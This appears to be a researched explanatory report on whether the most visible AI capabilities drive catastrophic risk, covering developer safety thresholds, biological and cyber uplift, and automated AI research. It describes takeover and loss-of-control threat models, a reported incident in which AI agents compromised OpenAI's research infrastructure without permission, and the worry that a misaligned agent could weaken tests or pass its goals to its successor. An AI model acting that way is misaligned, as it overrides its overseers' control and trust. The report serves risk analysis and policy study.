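# Are the most visible AI capabilities the ones that drive catastrophic risk?

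## What makes an AI capability visible, and what makes it catastrophic?

General-purpose AI is software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of work, such as writing text and code, making images and video, and operating a computer. A handful of companies known as frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable systems. Most people know the technology as a chat window, or as images and videos in a social media feed. Many researchers who study the worst outcomes of AI worry more about two abilities that few people see in use. One is agentic coding, in which AI writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little supervision. The other is AI research automation, the use of AI to build better AI.

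August 2026 offers an example of each kind. On 30 August an X user posted an AI video of a young man riding an elephant, which takes a ramp and then performs feats no elephant could manage. The clip was part of a running joke about videos that older relatives would think were real. Novak (2026) noted in *This Is the Kind of Video Your Mom Will See* that people were sharing these videos, which rarely happens with AI material. Inside OpenAI, meanwhile, coding agents were writing research code and monitoring training runs, though people still set the research priorities. By mid-August the research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025.

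OpenAI does not say whether those agents ran on a model available to its customers. A developer can also give this work to an unreleased model, a practice called internal deployment. Nobody outside the company can then try the system that is helping to build its successor.

### Salience, observability and legibility

The elephant video is visible in every sense, while the research agents are visible in hardly any. Many other capabilities are visible in some senses but not others, so whether they count as visible depends on which sense is meant.

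Salience is how much attention a capability gets from the public, the press and politicians. It can be high even when outsiders can check very little. On 5 November 2026 the news agency AP (2026) reported a finding by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. For a day or so, the finding put AI research automation in the general news. Readers could not examine the acceleration for themselves, because Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top. The estimate also runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, as Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Choosing within that range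 takes a specialist, so lay readers could do little with the numbers that remained.

A capability is observable when people outside the developer can use or test the system that has it. Anyone can download Evo 2, an AI model of DNA, so its capabilities are observable, but they have little other visibility. Few people outside biology have heard of the model, and its output looks like a long string of letters to a lay person. Observability comes in degrees. METR's team spent 11 weeks on its assessment, saw performance data on unreleased Anthropic models and interviewed roughly 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to the models. The team had far more access than the public gets, but much less than a customer gets with a released model.

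A capability is legible if a non-expert who sees its output can tell how good it is and whether it is improving. Image generation is legible even when a company has shown its generator to nobody, because the first outsider to see a picture will quickly form a fair opinion of it. Research mathematics is much less legible. A developer can post a new proof publicly, and proof-checking software can confirm every step, but most readers still can't tell whether the theorem is important or routine. Posting the proof also doesn't make the capability observable if the developer keeps the model that found it internal.

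Even in video, AI progress may be getting harder to see. For *FAKE Video Of Giant Sea Worm Emerging Behind Cruise Ship Is AI-Generated* (November 2026), fact-checkers at Lead Stories searched for news reports of the worm and ran the clip through two detection services, though the subject alone might have seemed enough to show it was fake. The services rated the clip 99.9% and 78% likely to contain AI material. Viewers can follow a video generator's progress while its mistakes are visible, but they will notice little further improvement once its clips pass for real footage.

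A capability is visible if it scores high on salience, observability and legibility. Image generation scores high on all three, but few of the abilities that worry risk researchers score high on more than one or two.

### Routes to catastrophe

Catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, or of a lasting loss of human control or political freedom. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier developers, sets a lower threshold, under which a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of property damage. A bad industrial accident can meet that threshold. The legal definition is useful for deciding when a company must report something, but it includes events from which a society recovers within months. Most of the argument about AI and catastrophe concerns events from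 which a society might not recover.

Three routes to catastrophe recur in the literature, and the most familiar is misuse, especially for biological or cyber attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, reports that AI systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, and that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a more recent expert consensus that progress in tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise an attacker needs. It is hard to establish how much the need for materials and equipment still holds attackers back. The evidence on cyber attacks is firmer. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and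 criminals and state-linked attackers already use such tools. A catastrophic cyber attack would have to do something like disable a country's power or water for a long time, which is much harder than breaking into a company.

Loss of control is the route to catastrophe that requires no human wrongdoer. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Other definitions are looser. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, leaves open whether people might recover control afterwards. To clarify the term, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, ranked scenarios by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop. The mildest, "deviation", covers harm that people contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control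 does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, and their example is human extinction.

The scale helps classify incidents that are real but small. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down part of its training system and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. This appears to be a deviation, an unwelcome event that the company could interrupt. Calling it a catastrophe would be a mistake, and so would dismissing it as science fiction. The *International AI Safety Report* judged that the systems of its time lacked the abilities needed for a true loss of control, but its evidence stops before December 2025, so that judgement is dated.

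On the remaining route, a small group of people uses AI to seize power, and the AI may do exactly as they tell it. Coups have traditionally needed many conspirators, any of whom could refuse or talk. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research describes a hypothetical case in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their firm's next system and begin to use it for their own ends. If AI comes to run much of a country's military, a hidden backdoor or an insider's secret instructions could also turn it against the government. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses this possibility alongside slower paths, such as a company turning a temporary technical lead into permanent dominance. Nobody has attempted to seize power this way, so the case for this risk depends on how plausible one finds the steps in these scenarios.

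### Capability, model and product

A capability is something an AI system can do. A model is the trained program that can do it, along with thousands of other things. A product is the form in which a company sells the model, such as a chat window or a coding tool, with a price and a set of filters. In everyday talk, people use the three interchangeably. Someone who calls a chatbot harmless usually means that the uses they have seen are harmless. Those uses reflect the product and the person's own habits, and they give little evidence about the model.

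The model behind a chat window can write a birthday poem and, if its filters fail, malware. A model that programs well enough to be worth paying for can also help a criminal who programs, and one that summarises scientific papers for students might do the same for someone planning an attack.

Whether a capability causes damage also depends on what surrounds the model. Stix and colleagues separate a system's capabilities from its deployment context (the task and the setting), its affordances (the means it has of acting on the world) and its permissions (what it is authorised to do with those means). For example, a model might draft code in a chat window and wait for a person to copy it out. If the same model had a command line, a set of company passwords and a night without supervision, its errors would reach real machines, even though its training had not changed.

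On 7 August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might have what its safety policy classes as critical cyber capabilities. In response, the company required staff to run Astra only in higher-security research environments. The restriction applied to the whole model, including any harmless capabilities it had.

### A provisional map

A capability can be more or less visible and more or less dangerous, which gives four combinations. The table shows one capability for each, classified by what it could do or lead to technically, without considering the money it earns.

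| | On a route to catastrophe | Not clearly on any route |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible** | Persuasive conversation | Image and video generation |
| **Not visible** | AI research automation | Forecasting for disaster management |

All of these placements are provisional and have yet to be tested against evidence. Persuasion is in the top row because anyone can argue with a chatbot, but it may be less legible than it looks, since people may misjudge how much a chatbot has changed their minds. It is in the left column because a group that wants power needs to win people over, and because, as Stix and colleagues warn, a future system might talk poorly informed users into granting it more permissions. AI research automation is also an awkward fit for its cell, because tuning a training run does no harm in itself. The danger is that it produces a more capable model, which could then be used on any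 of the routes, and that an agent with access to a developer's research systems is well placed to interfere with them.

AI-generated media does cause harm, and the evidence for that is better than for most of the risks in this field. Video generation is still in the harmless column because fraud and fake footage are a long way from mass death or the end of political freedom. Anyone who wants to move it to the left has to explain how they could lead to catastrophe. Disaster forecasting is included to show that an obscure capability isn't necessarily dangerous.

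### Direct and indirect effects

A capability raises risk directly when someone, or the AI system itself, uses it to do harm. It raises risk indirectly when it attracts money or competitors that speed up the development of other capabilities. Suppose a video generator that makes only harmless videos brings a company millions of subscribers. The company spends the income on chips to train a better coding model, and a competitor sees this and decides to spend more as well.

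The argument depends on resources moving easily from one use to another, and there is a little evidence that they do. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%. Use by other classes of model rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the loss, and some researchers told OpenAI they had found other uses for the chips. This is consistent with computing power shifting to other uses when one is restricted, but it covers only one week at one company, and the chips moved from one kind of model research to another, not from video to coding.

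These distinctions divide the worry about hidden AI capabilities into three claims. The first is that the dangerous capabilities are the less visible ones. This claim fails if many capabilities belong in the table's top left cell, or if visible and dangerous capabilities are so closely linked within the same models that sorting them is pointless.

The second claim is that attention and money go to the wrong capabilities, but "wrong" means something different for each. People who fear the automation of AI research generally want it to get more public attention, which brings scrutiny, but not more investment, which would bring it sooner. By their standard, both attention and money are misdirected if the press focuses on chatbots while investors fund coding agents. If investors also focus on chatbots, only the attention is misdirected, unless the money spent on chatbots also speeds up research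 automation.

The third claim is that hidden progress in any capability is dangerous because people cannot prepare for or govern what they do not know about. Lovely (2025) made an early version of this argument in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*. The claim could be true even if the first were false. For example, the public may know about a persuasive chatbot but not about a much stronger version inside the company. The third claim could also be false while the first is true, if regulators and independent evaluators saw enough of the internal systems that the public's ignorance did little harm.

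## Which capabilities do safety frameworks and laws single out?

Assessing whether the dangerous capabilities are the less visible ones requires a list of dangerous capabilities. Many developers provide one in their safety policies, which set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. Twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eleven covered chemical or biological weapons. Ten covered cyber attacks, and another listed malware. Only six covered the automation of AI research.

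### What the companies' thresholds cover

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) have the most detailed policies. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and is the fourth revision since a complete rewrite in February. OpenAI was still applying its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in August 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. The table paraphrases the thresholds in all three policies, using the September 2025 wording for Google DeepMind's.

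| Company | Capability | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use one | Filters on dangerous requests, vetting for exempt users, stronger security |
| | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need | The same protections for more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers |
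| | Sabotage by misaligned AI | People rely heavily on the AI, and it has sensitive access and some capacity for subterfuge | Public reports on the AI's abilities, behaviour and monitoring |
| | Automated research | Can replace all the company's researchers, or AI progress doubles in speed | Security projects, logs of all critical AI development, outside review |
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps experts create dangerous new ones, or completes the laboratory work unaided | High: safeguards before release, and security. Critical: safeguards during development too |
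| | Cyber attack | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided | As above, plus safeguards against misalignment at High |
| | AI self-improvement | High: equivalent to giving every researcher a good mid-career engineer. Critical: fully automated AI research | High: security. Critical: safeguards during development |
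| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm | Security, and a safety review before release |
| | Cyber attack | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm | As above |
| | Harmful manipulation | Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | As above |
| | AI research and misalignment | Substantially accelerates or fully automates AI research | As above, and a review before large-scale internal use |

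A "misaligned" AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind treated misalignment and AI research as separate risks until it merged them in April, as the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains. Anthropic's misalignment threshold is unusual because it depends partly on how people use a model. A model that is below the threshold when used for chat could cross it once a company lets it help train its successor.

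The largest gap in the table is that Anthropic has no threshold for cyber attack. The company does test each new model's hacking skills, and it restricts cyber capabilities through other rules. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, only vetted people and organisations can use that model directly. Everyone else gets Claude Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter limits on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* extended the company's restrictions to new ways of breaking widely used encryption.

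None of the three policies has a threshold for image or video generation, and Anthropic's does not mention either. Among the twelve companies METR covers, the nearest entries are child sexual exploitation, which Cohere lists, and manipulation, which Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list. OpenAI stopped specifically evaluating persuasion in April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The companies may still regard fake images as a serious harm. Anthropic says it addresses harms short of catastrophe in other policies.

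### How binding the thresholds are

Reaching a threshold does not necessarily make a developer pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if others do not. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be right, but the change makes the thresholds less of a barrier than they were.

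OpenAI's highest threshold, Critical, got its first serious test in August 2026. When OpenAI adopted the framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not specified what it would do on reaching Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) concluded that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in its model Astra, and OpenAI restricted the model without waiting for proof. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described work to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training. A threshold can evidently change what a company does, even if the company decides on its response late.

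### The lists in law

Under California's SB 53, a risk counts as catastrophic only if it meets the damage threshold described earlier and the harm comes about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

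The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Like the company policies, the code doesn't list image or video generation, although someone could use generated images and videos to manipulate people.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups risks without ranking them. Malicious use covers criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyber attacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks cover effects on jobs and human autonomy. Fake images and video are prominent in the report, under criminal content, but so are many other harms that nobody would call catastrophic. Fake images and video drop out of lists that cover only the worst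 outcomes rather than harm in general.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for AI research automation. Anthropic said in a securities filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met its own threshold, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. But SB 53 does not list research automation as a way that catastrophic harm comes about, and it is not one of the four risks in the EU's code. The laws mostly list harmful events, whereas automated research is a capability that might lead to several of them.

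### Biology: from advice to attack

To carry out a biological attack, someone has to choose an agent, obtain or make it, produce enough of it, keep it effective and spread it. Published work covers much of the theory, but laboratory work is hard to learn from text because experiments fail for reasons that written instructions leave out. An AI that can work out what went wrong could replace some of the help a novice would get from an experienced colleague, but it cannot supply the materials or equipment. For a novel weapon, the main constraint is design expertise, and AI help with design would matter more to a skilled team than to a novice.

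Anthropic's two weapons thresholds match these two cases. The lower one concerns someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree who wants to make a known weapon. The higher one concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities that, without AI help, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. The weapons could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

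The most direct evidence on novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomized trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is good evidence against the idea that those models could turn any determined beginner into a competent laboratory worker. A trial of this size can miss a modest effect, however, so it is weaker evidence that the models gave no uplift at all, meaning no improvement over what people could do without AI. The models are also more than a year old.

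Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices. That decision is consistent with the trial, which tested whether an effect could be detected, not whether a danger could be excluded. When the potential harm is severe, a company can reasonably take precautions before anyone has measured the uplift.

Anthropic has since gone further than "cannot rule out". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having reached the threshold for known weapons but not the threshold for novel weapons. The model performed much like Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the novel-weapons threshold. In November Anthropic made the same judgement about Claude Mythos 5.2.

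The tests behind that last judgement suggest that Mythos 5.2 saves experts a great deal of time, but that the plans they produce with it are still poor. Anthropic gave teams 16 hours to complete a task with the model. One scenario involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another involved rare earths. Of the 32 participants in these two scenarios, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Yet no team has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

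Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quoted these results and agreed that the model fell short of the higher threshold. But he complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have crossed it, and he doubted that its methods would catch a sudden jump in advance. His complaint is fair, because every new model does somewhat better than the last, and without a stated limit Anthropic can keep calling each improvement modest.

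### Cyber attack: more attackers before worse attacks

A cyber attacker finds a weakness in a system, writes code to exploit it, gets in, extends their access and steals data or causes damage. AI could help at each stage. Because the work happens in software, an agent can try something, see at once whether it worked and try again, whereas in biology a person usually has to do the experiment and wait. AI therefore matters most for finding weaknesses and attacking many targets at once. It matters less for the last stage of a catastrophic attack, which is keeping something like a power grid out of action while engineers try to restore it. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses, and they benefit if they fix them before attackers exploit them.

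AI's technical skill at cybersecurity has been rising quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, combined several cybersecurity benchmarks into a single score. On that score, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Anthropic has since released stronger models, but its tests of Opus 5.5 gave no sign that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities.

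So far, AI has mainly affected the number of real cyberattacks. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they were not novel, and the agency thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen (CyberScoop, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

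This is much better evidence of actual harm than anyone has for biology, though it isn't evidence of catastrophic harm. The agency could describe only the attacks it knew about, and the most skilled attackers are the most likely to go unnoticed. The use of open models also shows a limit of the thresholds, because Anthropic and OpenAI can restrict their own models but not one that an attacker has downloaded from another developer.

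Anthropic sets more elaborate thresholds for biology than for cyber attacks, even though cyber attacks do more observable damage. That makes sense if the thresholds are based on the worst plausible outcome. A successful biological weapon could kill as many people as a pandemic, so even a small chance of helping someone build one deserves attention.

### Do the lists reflect the danger or the companies?

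The companies wrote these policies about their own products, so critics can reasonably suspect that the lists favour risks that are easy to test or convenient to discuss. For example, Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but for now the company tests only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. The EU's code creates a similar bias by requiring developers to define risk levels that they can measure.

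Companies can also change the thresholds. In 2025 Anthropic's weapons thresholds included radiological and nuclear weapons, but the current ones cover only chemical and biological weapons. In May 2026 it revised the threshold for novel weapons, saying the new version better matched the threat it was worried about. The change may well be an improvement, but no outside body had to approve it. The commentary on Google DeepMind's policy similarly criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgement with little external accountability.

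Commercial interest does not explain everything on the lists. Companies want to automate AI research, and setting a threshold for it invites scrutiny of their own goal. OpenAI restricted a model it was still developing because of its cyber threshold. But calling a model dangerous also advertises how capable it is, so motives alone can't settle how much commercial interest shaped the lists.

Governments and independent researchers have identified much the same risks as the companies, but these groups did not arrive at them separately. METR introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023. According to GovAI, the company frameworks then served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and also chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code. If the early lists overlooked something,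 the later ones could easily have repeated the omission.

The better evidence for including biology and cyber attack does not depend on the lists. Governments agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972, long before any AI company existed, and the UK's cyber agency was reporting attacks that had already happened, so both would probably belong on the list whoever wrote it. AI research automation has less of this kind of support. Half of the companies METR covered left it out and the laws do not list it separately, so the case for including it has to rest on what automated research could lead to.

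The overlap between authors matters most for what all the lists leave out. None of the three companies has a threshold for AI that could help a small group seize power, and neither SB 53 nor the EU's code lists that risk. Anthropic comes closest, recommending that once AI can automate research, developers should prevent even their own chief executives from using it to cause catastrophic harm. But this is one of the industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. The omission may reflect how hard it is to test for such a capability. It is also consistent with companies having written the first lists with misuse by outsiders in mind.

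## How do coding agents and automated AI research raise the risk?

The main worry about automated research is a feedback loop. Coding agents write research code, which lets researchers test more ideas. Some of the ideas work, so the next model is better and does a larger share of the research. If each round makes the next one quicker, progress could become too fast for people to supervise. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion, or a software intelligence explosion if it needs no new chips.

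### One turn of the loop

Building a better model takes a series of jobs. Someone proposes an improvement, designs an evaluation for it, writes the infrastructure, tests the idea at scale, looks for errors or unsafe behaviour during training, and merges what works into the main training run. A delay at any stage can slow the whole process, as 龙 explains in *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, a Chinese account of the data OpenAI published in September 2026.

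So far agents have mostly taken over the middle stages of research. Between January and August 2026, OpenAI's researchers gave agents more work of every kind, but the largest increases were in writing research and infrastructure code, in technical help and review, and in launching and debugging runs. Deciding what to work on, or when to stop, remained a tiny share of the agents' work. OpenAI calls the result an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

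Similarly, an Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI help had led them to try far more (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though staff saw "signs of life" (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

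Better training methods, data and model designs can all make AI more capable on the chips a company already has, as Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues. This weakens a common objection to runaway progress, that chip factories take years to build. Software progress is also much harder to see from outside the company than a new factory.

### How speed becomes danger

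Faster research leaves less time to test and fix each model. Suppose a developer trains a new generation every year, spends three months finding out how it misbehaves, and another three fixing the problems. If research becomes four times as fast and testing takes just as long, the next generation is ready before anyone has started fixing the last one.

Testing might also change. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, and that such systems could help solve misalignment. This argument holds only if AI speeds up safety work about as much as it speeds up everything else. There is some reason to doubt that it will, because the best evidence of acceleration comes from tasks whose answers someone can check, and testers can't check in the same way whether a model is hiding something from them.

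A faster loop could also give one company a sudden lead. If a company six months ahead of its nearest rival doubled its pace and the rival didn't, the company would be 18 months ahead a year later, measured at the old pace. A lead that size would give a few people inside the company the sort of advantage they would need to seize power. It could also give a careful company room to slow down, but the rival would have more reason to skip its own tests to catch up.

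The remaining danger is that a misaligned model helps build its successor. An agent that writes training code, prepares data and grades results has many chances to pass on its own goals or weaken a test. People could catch this by reading the agent's work, but OpenAI's research agents were already doing three times as much work as its staff, measured in hours, so people can read only some of it. The agents that compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July 2026 gained access without permission, which is well short of reshaping a successor. Supervision may also get harder. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic has told prospective investors it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as its own AI speeds up its work.

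Leaders at both companies share the worry. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), and OpenAI's chief scientist said he hoped for a slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*).

### When does the loop run away?

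In this loop, better AI supplies more research effort, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. A short calculation shows which effect is larger.

Let A be the quality of AI software, meaning how much it can do with a fixed stock of chips. Let R be all the research effort so far, and suppose that A = R^r. Each doubling of total effort then multiplies quality by 2^r, so r measures how well research pays. Now suppose AI does all the research and supplies effort in proportion to its own quality. If c is a constant, effort accumulates at the rate

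dR/dt = cA = cR^r

and the growth rate of quality is

(dA/dt)/A = rcR^(r−1).

If r is below 1, the exponent r − 1 is negative, so the growth rate falls as effort accumulates, and each doubling of AI quality takes longer than the last. If r is 1, the growth rate stays constant. If r is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, and in the equation quality becomes infinite by a fixed date. Real software would reach some limit first, so the equation is useful for predicting whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not where it ends.

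In this model, each doubling of quality takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before. The table shows the case where the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Second doubling | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 25 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 6 years |
| 2.0 | 8.5 months | 3.3 years |

When r is slightly above or below 1, progress at first differs little from steady growth. At r = 1.2, for example, the second doubling comes only about six weeks sooner than it would with steady growth, so an observer with noisy data would have trouble telling that a runaway had begun.

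Nobody knows r well enough to say which row of the table applies. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The estimates put a lot of probability on values above 1, but they also include values below it. Estimating r requires measures of research effort and the resulting progress, and both measures are poor. A more recent review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), concludes that diminishing returns probably would not prevent an explosion, though it too warns that the data are thin and the models simplified.

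Some forecasts also estimate how fast the explosion would be. One reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* objected that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses from five laboratory employees. Similar caution applies to the table above, because its arithmetic is exact but its results are as uncertain as the value of r.

### Chips and other bottlenecks

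The most serious objection to the equation is that it leaves out computing power. An AI researcher with many ideas still has to test them, and each test uses chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest a software explosion is impossible. If researchers can learn most of what they need from small models, chips matter much less. The review finds the evidence mixed and does not settle which is true.

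Training runs also take time, however good the researchers are. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that runs could get shorter as the loop proceeds, because better algorithms have historically made both training and experiments more efficient.

Human work is also a bottleneck. If a researcher spends half their time coding and an agent makes coding eight times faster, a project takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 of the time it used to, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace. Research can speed up further only if AI also helps with the other half of the work. If AI doubled the speed of that half, with coding still eight times faster, research would go 3.2 times as fast.

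Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what this might imply for research as a whole.

The calculation above assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of code, so code output can rise only as fast as research does and can at most double. An eightfold rise means that researchers have changed how they work, perhaps by running ten quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Kwa therefore used a standard economic formula that lets code partly replace other work. If coding and everything else have equal weight, and AI helps only with coding, eight times as much code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

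Some of that code may be worth little. In a trial from early 2025, programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for the same job when they could use AI, though the estimate was very uncertain. Correcting for the extra lines lowers the 2.8 estimate to about 2.1. Kwa's central estimate was roughly 2.5. Nate Rush, a METR colleague, thought the argument might not hold if AI code were 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it had very low value. Under those assumptions, the same formula gives 1.6.

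Even if each researcher produced 2.8 times as much, AI research would speed up by less than that, because it also depends on chips. Under one rough formula, which raises labour to the power 0.55, it would move about 1.8 times as fast. The fixed-code calculation gives the same result for a different reason.

A controlled experiment would be better than any of these formulas, and METR tried to run one. Its earlier trial had found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in the first half of 2025, although the developers thought they were faster. METR began a follow-up that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those developers may well be the people AI helps most, so the results probably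 understate the benefit. The researchers also could not time tasks reliably when one person had several agents running at once.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic avoided these problems by examining the models the research produced rather than the hours spent on it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR did not request or get access to the unreleased models.

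The main finding of a doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. Most of the team agreed on it, but a multiplier closer to 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence is a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. METR calculated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not choices such as which models to include and how to treat task difficulty. Changing the assumption about difficulty produces a wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

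When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because the index scores Anthropic's earlier models too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The unreleased models make it hard to believe that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos, its largest type of model, and then carried on at the old pace, as one could argue from the public models alone. Adding the recent unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. There may still have been a jump. An online commenter who redrew METR's graph, dprkay (2026), found in *dprkay's Shortform* that the scores fit fairly well with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. On dprkay's reading, the speed-up was around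 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

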